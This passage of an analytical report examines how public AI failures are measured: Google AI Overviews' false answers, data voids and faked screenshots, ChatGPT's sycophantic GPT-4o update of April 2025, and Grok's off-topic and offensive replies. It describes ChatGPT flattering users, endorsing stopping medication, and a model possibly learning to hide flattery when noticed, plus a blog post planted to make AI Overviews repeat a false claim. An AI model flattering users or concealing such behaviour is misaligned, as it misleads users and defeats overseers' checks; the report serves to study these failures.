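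The same defence doesn't apply to the glue answer. In Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, Casey Newton accepted that some of the failing queries were odd, but argued that asking how to get cheese to stick to pizza, or about the religion of US presidents, was a straightforward use of a search engine. VERIFY found a more worrying example when its staff searched for "va stimulus check" after readers asked about stimulus payments for veterans. The overview repeated a false claim from dubious websites that the Department of Veterans Affairs would be sending such payments. Someone hoping for the money would have had no reason to find this answer funny or to post it.

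Rare questions can also add up to many searches. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. If only one in 100,000 fell into a data void, that would be about 137,000 searches a day, even if no two people typed the same thing. So even if the failures came from "generally very uncommon queries," as a spokesperson said, many people could still have received bad answers.

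Newton ran a search and was told to eat one to three rocks a day. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) includes another reporter's result, which was worded differently and said that "the right rocks" contain minerals important for health. Neither journalist counted attempts, but as with Gemini's German soldiers, their results suggest that the query, though rare, produced a bad answer a substantial share of the time.

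Google said it had since made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire and user-generated content. But users later found that if they invented a saying and searched for it with the word "meaning", the overview would often explain it. One overview explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that nobody can trick the same person a second time. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a test with "milk the thunder". The overview cited an article that did not contain the phrase, only the real expressions "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk".

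Reid's account fits these invented sayings less well than it fits the advice to eat rocks. *The Onion* had recommended eating rocks, but no page had defined "milk the thunder", so the model must have made the definition up. Straight Arrow News noted that not every random phrase worked.

### News coverage as a source for new answers

In June 2024, Colin McMillen, a software developer, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and found that Google was recommending glue again. Roytburg reports that this time the overview cited a Business Insider article about the first recommendation. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) called this a recursive loop. According to 9to5Google, The Verge got the same result and also found the advice in a featured snippet, an older Google feature that displays a passage from a web page above the other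 results.

Before May 2024, hardly any page gave a quantity of glue for pizza. A few weeks later, many news sites did, and search engines tend to rank such sites well. A search on the subject would retrieve those reports, and the model could repeat the figure without the ridicule. Bing's chatbot had retrieved stories about itself in the same way, and Grok would later repeat a meme about itself. This feedback needs no new training, so it can begin as soon as the search engine indexes the first article.

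The second glue answer is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the first. The original query was about cheese, but McMillen's assumed that glue belonged on pizza, and few people would type that unless they had heard the story. The second answer does show a limit of Google's fix, because restricting forum posts cannot keep out a forum joke once respectable newspapers have quoted it.

Other people have filled data voids on purpose. In the 2000s, pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography on so many websites that the biography became Google's top result for the phrase. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop this "Google bombing". Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, tried a newer version of the trick after Lily Ray, who works in search marketing, told him how easily people could manipulate AI Overviews. He published a blog post that ranked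 him first among technology journalists at a fictional hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google was presenting his victory as fact.

Google responded that most examples like this were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That is fair for searches about hot dogs, but Ray's point was that anyone can claim to be an expert in a blog post, and people do search for experts before they hire them.

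### Faked screenshots and how to check one

Reid also wrote that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". She said that answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Faking an overview takes little skill, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot.

The fakes spread about as widely as the real answers. One screenshot showed Google saying that it is always safe to leave a dog in a hot car and crediting the Beatles with a song about it. The screenshot got more than 51,000 likes in a day. Walker's page presents it as a genuine error, although its subject is on Reid's list. Another screenshot, which Walker judged to be a likely parody, listed two invented gay characters from *Star Wars*. It had 3.7 million views, compared with 3.2 million for one of the posts about glue.

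News outlets also mistook fakes for real answers. In one fake, Google appeared to suggest that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. A *Guardian* headline said the search tool "reportedly" told users to jump off a bridge and eat rocks, though only the rocks answer was real. Quartz presented the bridge answer as real in an article that also quoted Reid's denial. The *New York Times* briefly treated an altered image as genuine and then issued a correction, according to a note that X users attached to a post of the image. The note is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024).

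Some of the checks were more independent than others. A second note in the Birdwatch Archive links to an article by Snopes, a fact-checking website, about the depression screenshot, but the note's evidence is a Google spokeswoman's denial. Google can check its production logs to see what it showed people, but it also has an obvious interest in calling embarrassing images fake. Its denials are more believable because it admitted to VERIFY that the answers about rocks, glue and Obama were real.

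In Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)*, Google said it had seen examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", which blurred the difference between the two. A screenshot that nobody can reproduce isn't necessarily doctored, because Google may generate a different overview for each search. For *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, Full Fact tested several frames from one fake video of destroyed Russian warplanes and got several different overviews.

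Reid encouraged people to run the search themselves. A successful rerun soon after the screenshot appeared is strong evidence that it was real, but a failed one may mean very little. Suppose a genuine bad answer appears in 40% of searches for its query. Five reruns would all miss it only 8% of the time (0.6⁵), while they would always miss a fake, so five misses would be about 13 times as likely with a fake screenshot as with a genuine one. If there were also an 80% chance that Google had already removed the answer, five misses would occur 82% of the time even for a genuine screenshot, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. Newton noted that the rock diet had gone by the time his article appeared, and *Fortune*'s reporters could get no overview for pizza and glue.

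A tester who later gets the same answer as a screenshot can also be misled. Coverage of a fake answer could in principle fill a data void, as coverage of the glue answer did, and lead Google to give the fake answer for real. The tester should therefore check which pages the overview cites and whether they are older than the screenshot.

A share link that the company hosts would prove that Google gave the answer, since users can't alter it. The address of a Google results page isn't enough, because opening it runs the search again. A copy of the results page saved by an independent service such as the Internet Archive would be nearly as good as a share link, but these services rarely capture a page that Google creates for one search. Archived copies of the cited source are easier to find. They can show that a joke about glue predates the screenshot, which makes the answer plausible but doesn't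 prove that Google gave it.

Readers can't reliably tell a real overview from a fake by how silly it sounds. In one widely shared overview, Andrew Jackson graduated from the University of Wisconsin in 2005. A system could easily produce that claim by confusing the president with a later graduate of the same name, even though it sounds like satire. Popular Science admitted that it could not tell which examples were hoaxes. Newton thought the fakes hardly mattered, because nearly any screenshot seemed believable once Google had really recommended eating rocks.

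### One query in 7 million

The only failure rate in Reid's post is for content policy violations, which Google put at fewer than one in 7 million "unique queries" that produced an overview. She defined violations as overviews with potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited information. The figure doesn't show how often overviews were wrong, because an error such as the wrong date for a museum's opening isn't a violation. Reid didn't say whether the glue answer counted as potentially harmful.

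The denominator is also unusual, because "unique queries" presumably means that Google counted each wording once, however many people searched for it. If 100,000 people typed the same words and all received dangerous advice, that would count as one violation. A rate per search, which is closer to the risk an average user faces, could be much higher or lower. The count also includes only the violations Google found, and Reid didn't explain how the company looked for them.

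Reid said overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets but gave no percentage for either. A very low rate of violations does not necessarily protect Google in court. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reported a ruling against the company in June 2026.

### The Oumi test

The best-known attempt to measure errors came two years after the launch, when the *New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test AI Overviews with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. The newspaper's article, which appears in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of answers were correct in October 2025, when the Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

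Webb (2026) explains the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, published on the company's own website. A program typed each question into Google, saved a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages the overview cited. If no overview appeared, the program waited and tried again several times. GPT-5 then compared the answer with SimpleQA's reference answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

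The program could assess an overview only if it found the exact passage behind every citation, so Webb's breakdown for Gemini 3 covers 1,609 of the 4,326 questions. Of these, 1,472 received a correct answer and 137 a wrong one, a failure rate of about 8.5%, with a margin of sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether overviews with easily traceable citations are as accurate as the rest.

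It also makes the improvement between the two rounds harder to measure. Oumi could compare the two models directly on only 158 questions, where accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a net gain of about eight answers. The overviews also became harder to check. The *Times* reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their sources rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. Webb's breakdown of the 158 questions gives the same two percentages, but as shares of all the answers, which would make them about 42% and 60% of the correct ones.

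OpenAI designed the SimpleQA test to be hard. According to Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, people browsed the web and wrote questions that had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Each question also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, reports that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. Choosing questions that a model has already failed produces a higher failure rate than ordinary questions would.

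Other features of SimpleQA make it easier for a search engine. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI intended it for models without internet access, whereas Google can look the answers up. Because the question writers found every answer on the web, none of the questions falls into a data void. Neither the rock query nor the search that opens the *Times* article could have been in the test. In that search, a man in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and Google replied that there were no credible reports of his death. The test therefore does not measure two kinds of failure that real users met, and nobody knows whether the failure rate in ordinary searches is above or below 9%.

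Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that its questions don't resemble real searches, and that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the point about real searches was "somewhat valid". But he defended testing through the ordinary search page, since Google gives researchers no better access.

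Google researchers had documented the first problem before Oumi's test. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics in the original SimpleQA, and selected 1,000 questions for a cleaner version. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. But three points would matter here, because if 3% of the reference answers were wrong and the overviews had answered those questions correctly, about a third of the 137 recorded failures would be errors in SimpleQA.

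The objection to AI grading is weaker, because checking thousands of answers by hand would cost too much, and people can check the grader on a sample. But the sample Webb describes for the judgements about sources had only 25 overviews, and Oumi was testing Google with a product it wants to promote. An independent team could settle much of this by checking all 137 wrong answers by hand.

A lack of good information also does not explain some of the failures. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

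### Multiplying 9% by every search

The failure rate of about 9% that Oumi found is some 630,000 times Google's figure of one in 7 million. Both can be right, because Google counted policy violations among all queries that produced overviews in 2024, while Oumi counted wrong answers to deliberately difficult questions in 2026. Treating Google's figure as an error rate would make the product look almost perfect. News outlets made the opposite mistake by applying Oumi's figure to everything people search for.

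The *Times* reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. TechSpot estimated more than 57 million an hour, which is a tenth of all searches, although many searches produce no overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave a maximum of 225 billion a year, which is 9% of half of all searches.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) collected results for 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found overviews on 13.7% of them, and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the share of searches that show an overview, based on 5 trillion searches a year.

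| Share of searches with an overview | Share of overviews assumed wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |

Even the last row isn't a real estimate, because trending queries are not a random sample of searches and the 9% still comes from SimpleQA. If 1% of overviews in ordinary use were wrong, the last row would fall to about 800,000 an hour, less than a seventieth of TechSpot's figure. The share of searches with an overview also changes over time. During the 2024 affair, the marketing company BrightEdge estimated that it had fallen from 84% to 15%, though Google disputed the data because BrightEdge had used a narrow set of queries.

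These totals do not measure how many people would have been better informed without AI Overviews. The Decoder notes that Oumi did not compare the overviews with what users would have found by opening ordinary search results, which also contain errors.

The 2026 study also tested, without using SimpleQA, whether the cited pages supported the overviews' claims, which is a separate question from whether the claims were true. It broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported the finding in November as one claim in nine. Oumi had found a third of claims unsupported in its test, but the two studies used different queries and checking methods, so the lower figure doesn't show that Google improved.

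An unsupported claim may be true. In Oumi's data, most unsupported claims were in overviews that had answered the main question correctly. They still matter because the links are the only way the page gives readers to check the answer.

The closest thing to a direct test for health is *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of searches about baby care and pregnancy. When an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. That makes Reid's comparison less reassuring, since two features can be equally accurate and both be wrong quite often. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets included medical safeguards. An answer that left out a warning would be much harder to recognise as bad advice than the forged screenshot about smoking in pregnancy.

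## ChatGPT's flattery after the GPT-4o update, April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and users posted screenshots in which it praised them extravagantly. Google had defended AI Overviews by pointing out that almost nobody typed the queries behind the most ridiculous answers. OpenAI could not use this defense, because many of the flattered users had typed ordinary things. It had tested the new version on a sample of users before release, and presumably had data from far more conversations than any of its critics had seen. Although the data looked good, the critics were right, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

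Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to praise, agree with or validate a user more than the facts justify. A sycophantic chatbot may drop a correct answer when the user objects, call a poor idea brilliant, or assure someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. A kind reply isn't sycophantic if it is also honest, so cases of sycophancy are hard to count.

### From the update to the rollback

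According to OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. That Friday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". By Sunday, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the problem, published on Tuesday 29 April, called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable".

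The screenshots ranged from funny to alarming. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told a Reddit user who announced a plan to stop taking medication, "I am so proud of you". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes an exchange in which the chatbot appeared to reassure someone who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. The critics included Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, and Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that the model was supporting users' delusions, self-isolation and deceptive business ideas. OpenAI's second post confirmed that, besides flattering users, the model had been fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

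### How user feedback changed the model

OpenAI had made the update by training GPT-4o further, partly with reinforcement learning. In this process the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score each reply, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest version, the total is a weighted sum:

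reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that the developer gives it.

For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

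As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. The primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. The two are equal at 37.5%, so a small adjustment near that weight can reverse which reply the training encourages. Several small changes that each looked harmless could therefore make a model much more flattering when OpenAI combined them.

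OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and the company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that teams at OpenAI reached much the same conclusion, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

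Researchers already knew of this risk. Developers train preference models on people's choices between replies, then use them to score new replies. *PARROT* (2025) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues in which these models gave higher scores to answers that matched the user's beliefs.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test its personality and skills such as maths and coding. The April update's results generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and use of ChatGPT with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

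None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI knew how many people had tried the new version, but it had not counted the sycophantic replies they received, so it could not calculate a failure rate.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because flattery can raise approval without making a reply more useful. If flattery adds two percentage points to a model's approval rating, testing on a million users instead of a thousand only measures that misleading gain more precisely. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up data in training, so the A/B test was partly checking whether the model had learned to earn the approval that training rewarded.

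Later experiments support this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. A thumbs-up from one of these users would have shown that they were satisfied, but not that the advice was worse.

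OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" but had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In a more damaging account, employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. How much weight the testers' unease deserved, without hindsight, depends on how often testers feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine. OpenAI didn't report that rate in either post.

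### What made the screenshots good evidence

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, so the number of complaints proves little by itself, but their wording suggests that the flattery was frequent. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces posts in which Craig Weiss complained that ChatGPT "literally will validate everything I say" and Samuel Sparks wrote that it "almost always" treated an idea as incredible. A regular user who writes "almost always" is probably describing dozens of conversations, so the complaint gives a rough estimate of how often the flattery occurred. People exaggerate, and they remember irritating replies better than dull ones, but someone who had seen flattery in one reply out of 1,000 would hardly describe it that way.

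The prompts were also ordinary. People often ask ChatGPT for an opinion on an idea, so a high failure rate on such requests affects many people. Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing, by contrast, reveals little about how that chatbot handled everyday questions, such as one about cinema times.

Anyone with an account could also check the claim by describing a few bad ideas. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". One such result would be weak evidence, but similar results from many people who each invented their own bad idea are hard to explain by chance.

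Some of the most disturbing examples are weaker evidence of sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for "affirmations that celebrate this state", which it supplied. The reply was dangerous, but because the user had requested praise, it doesn't show that the model would have offered any unprompted. The medication screenshot shows no request for praise, but news outlets took it from Reddit, and readers could not tell what else the user had written.

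### Comparing complaints before and after the update

Because the update had a date, people could compare complaints from before and after it. If N is again the number of conversations, now in one week, p the rate of flattering replies and s the chance that one ends up in a public post, then on average:

posts after / posts before = (N₂ / N₁) × (p₂ / p₁) × (s₂ / s₁)

where 1 marks the week before the update and 2 the week after. If s stays the same, it cancels out. N changes little in a week and roughly cancels too, leaving the ratio of the two failure rates. Someone who has no idea whether ChatGPT flatters one user in ten or one in 10,000 can therefore still tell that it is flattering many more than it did last week.

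The increase in posts may overstate the increase in flattery, because the chance that a user would post a flattering reply also changed. Altman had told people that the personality was different, so they had a reason to look for changes. Once the first screenshots had spread, users were also more likely to notice and post flattery that they would have ignored a week earlier. Suppose there were 30 posts in the week before the update and 600 in the week after. If attention made each flattering reply five times as likely to be posted, the failure rate rose by a factor of four, not 20. The rate would have stayed the same only if attention had made each flattering reply 20 times as likely to be posted.

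Posts about other models can help separate the effect of the update from the effect of the publicity. On 27 April, one user complained that GPT-4.1, a different OpenAI model, was "WAY too cheery". The GPT-4o update could not have caused that, though the publicity may have prompted the post. If, for example, complaints about unchanged models rose fivefold in the same week, dividing the factor of 20 by five would give four, a better estimate of the update's effect. That estimate would still be too high if the publicity drew attention mainly to ChatGPT.

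The earliest complaints are the most useful because they come before much publicity, but in this case they began before the update. Weiss described the change as sudden in a post on 18 April, a week before the update. eWeek had already reported Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about ChatGPT's eagerness to please, and linked the problem to an update on 27 March. A few users may have received the new version early through the A/B test, but that can't explain thousands of upvotes. Altman blamed "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates.

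The complaints are therefore more consistent with two changes for the worse than with one sudden change on 25 April. They also cast doubt on whether the rollback fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to the late March version, one of the versions Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and that may well be true relative to the version it replaced, but even a large improvement could have left the chatbot sycophantic.

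Complaints are an even poorer guide to whether a fix has worked. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in *Fortune* (Goldman, 2025), warned that developers who try to remove sycophancy may instead teach a model to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious". Users would then rarely recognise the remaining flattery, so they would post few screenshots of it.

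### Measurements since the update

OpenAI published its first sycophancy figures in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with its next main model that August. During GPT-5's training, the company had scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled those of real users and might provoke a sycophantic reply. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower "thinking" version 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI did not explain the scale, so 0.145 doesn't necessarily mean that 14.5% of replies were sycophantic. If the test used the same kind of scoring as the training, it may also make GPT-5 look better than it is, as the thumbs-up data had done for the April update.

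OpenAI also measured sycophancy in real traffic, this time counting sycophantic replies instead of users' approval. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI published only the relative fall. A 69% drop could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the first would still leave tens of millions of sycophantic replies. The comparison also used the GPT-4o of summer 2025. OpenAI did not give a score for the April version in the system card or either post, so the size of the increase that users noticed remains unknown.

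Independent evidence also suggests that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarises an audit by Kirgis and colleagues, in which a language model played the user in 20-turn conversations on 14 high-risk or exploratory scenarios. The average intensity of sycophancy in ChatGPT fell by 53%, from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues defined sycophancy mainly as overt praise, so their test could miss the less obvious kind that worried Adler.

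Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from several companies. In the version of their paper published in *Science*, they found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Part of the study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, chosen because the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The earlier version of the paper reports that the models told 51% of these posters that they were not at fault.

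That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model choosing at random would have cleared half of them. For a better test, Klem and Peters took 1,000 conflicts from an existing benchmark that describes each one twice, once from each side, and had the model judge the narrator both times. Random choice would clear both narrators in 25% of cases. DeepSeek's model did so in 82.3% through its API, the interface for developers, and in 43.0% through its public website. Some of these verdicts may not be flattery, because a model that considered neither person at fault could express that only by clearing both.

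For three other measures, Klem and Peters used 1,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing of the conflict. In all, they collected 57,000 replies from four chatbots. The table shows how often the replies counted as sycophantic, averaged over all four measures.

| Chatbot | Public website | API |
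|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic in their public versions than through the API, so testing only the API would underestimate the sycophancy that the public encounters. Companies add instructions and other features to their public products, perhaps to make them warmer, but the study could not identify what caused the difference. Kirgis and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic through the API than in ChatGPT.

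The researchers chose conflicts in which one side was at fault, and one of the measures counts gently worded criticism as sycophantic, so the high percentages don't mean that ChatGPT flatters people in four conversations out of five. Different definitions of sycophancy can even reverse the ranking of models. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to users on factual questions, and the least sycophantic on the benchmark they adapted for their own study. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives figures that match SycEval's, with sycophancy in 58.2% of cases but a change from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

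For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million real conversations and kept about 639,000 from different users. In 37,657 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations, or about 3,400. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

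The 9% is far below the 63.8% for Claude's website in the table, mainly because the two studies used different conversations and definitions. Anthropic also used one of its own models to judge its own product, though staff checked a small subset of the results by hand. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's replies and 9% when they did not.

Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships in which the user pushed back. To test them, it had each model continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test compares the models on the same kind of difficult conversation, but it can't show how often either flatters an ordinary user, because the conversations came from users who sent them to Anthropic by pressing a thumbs-up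 or thumbs-down button.

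## Grok's offensive posts and images, 2025 and 2026

People can use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in public as well as in private. Since March 2025, they have been able to tag @grok in a post on Musk's social network X and get a reply that everyone can read. Outsiders can therefore collect these replies and count the failures, whereas only OpenAI could have counted how often ChatGPT flattered people in April 2025, because those conversations were private. Bystanders can also join in while a failure is still going on.

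Grok failed publicly three times within a year. In May 2025, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. In July, it praised Hitler. Around New Year 2026, it produced millions of sexualised images, many of them edited photographs of real people.

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, as X was then called. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that users baited Tay into making racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, in less than 24 hours. Microsoft took the chatbot down and apologised.

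### What outsiders can count

Grok posts its replies publicly, so users don't have to capture and post its failures. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that replies typically reached only small audiences in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, so a failure usually still has to be shared to spread widely. Most requests were unremarkable, with about 37% seeking information, 18% asking whether something was true, and only 0.4% attempting harassment.

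For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. Outsiders never had a comparable figure for Bing's chatbot. Annotators read the flagged replies and found that Grok was rarely abusive unprompted. Usually the user had told it to play a character or had been abusive first, and Grok had copied the tone.

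Even a very large sample can miss a famous failure. This one covers July 2025, when Grok was praising Hitler, yet the classifier flagged no reply as an attack on people's identity. The researchers collected roughly 150 conversations for every six hours that month, so they should have about 400 from the 16 hours that xAI says the fault lasted. If 1% of conversations had contained an antisemitic reply, there would be a 98% chance of finding at least one among 400. X deleted many of the offending posts, perhaps before the researchers could collect them, and Migliarini and colleagues describe their rate as a conservative lower bound because of such deletions. The classifier may also have missed phrases such as "every damn time", which is antisemitic only in context.

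*Fact-check?* (2026) had a similar problem. It recovered Grok's replies to only 75.3% of a sample of requests from January and February 2026, and it warns that a missing reply doesn't prove that Grok never answered.

The same study allows a rough estimate of how many requests Grok receives. A 10% sample of the replies in which users tagged Grok and wrote one of four English phrases, such as "is this true", contained about 48,000 requests over two months, which implies about 8,000 such requests a day. Bobek and colleagues classed 18% of the requests in their earlier sample as checking a claim. If the 8,000 made up that 18%, Grok was receiving about 46,000 requests a day, or 1,900 an hour. The true number is probably higher, because most of the requests in the earlier sample were not in English and there are many other ways to ask whether something is true.

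### South Africa in every conversation, May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Other users who asked about HBO Max's name change and cuts to Medicaid got similar answers. There is no good evidence that anyone is trying to exterminate white South Africans, but Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often promoted the claim.

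To test Grok, Matt Novak of Gizmodo replied to a photograph of a golden retriever puppy with the question "is this true?" Grok told him that the claim of a white genocide was "highly contested", according to Daily Kos' *Musk's AI bot can't stop babbling about the white genocide myth*. The photograph had no obvious connection to South Africa, so even one answer like this was good evidence that the fault was common that day.

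Others could search Grok's posts. Ars Technica searched its replies for "genocide" and "Boer" and found "dozens if not hundreds" that answered unrelated questions (*xAI's Grok suddenly can't stop bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa*, 2025). The search didn't measure what share of all replies these were, but it found too many for a rare accident. If Grok changed the subject to South Africa in only one of every 100,000 unrelated replies, fifty examples would take about five million replies, over 100 times the daily total estimated above.

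Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) reports that several of Grok's replies were soon no longer visible and that Axios could not immediately verify other users' screenshots. Ars Technica linked to archived copies, which are easier to make of a public post than of a Google AI Overview. Bobek and colleagues' sample covers 14 May but excludes exchanges in which the reply was no longer available, so the missing failure rate can't be calculated from it.

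The next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that the company did not say who had done it. In February, another change to the prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, which xAI blamed on a former OpenAI employee. This time, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its review of changes and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

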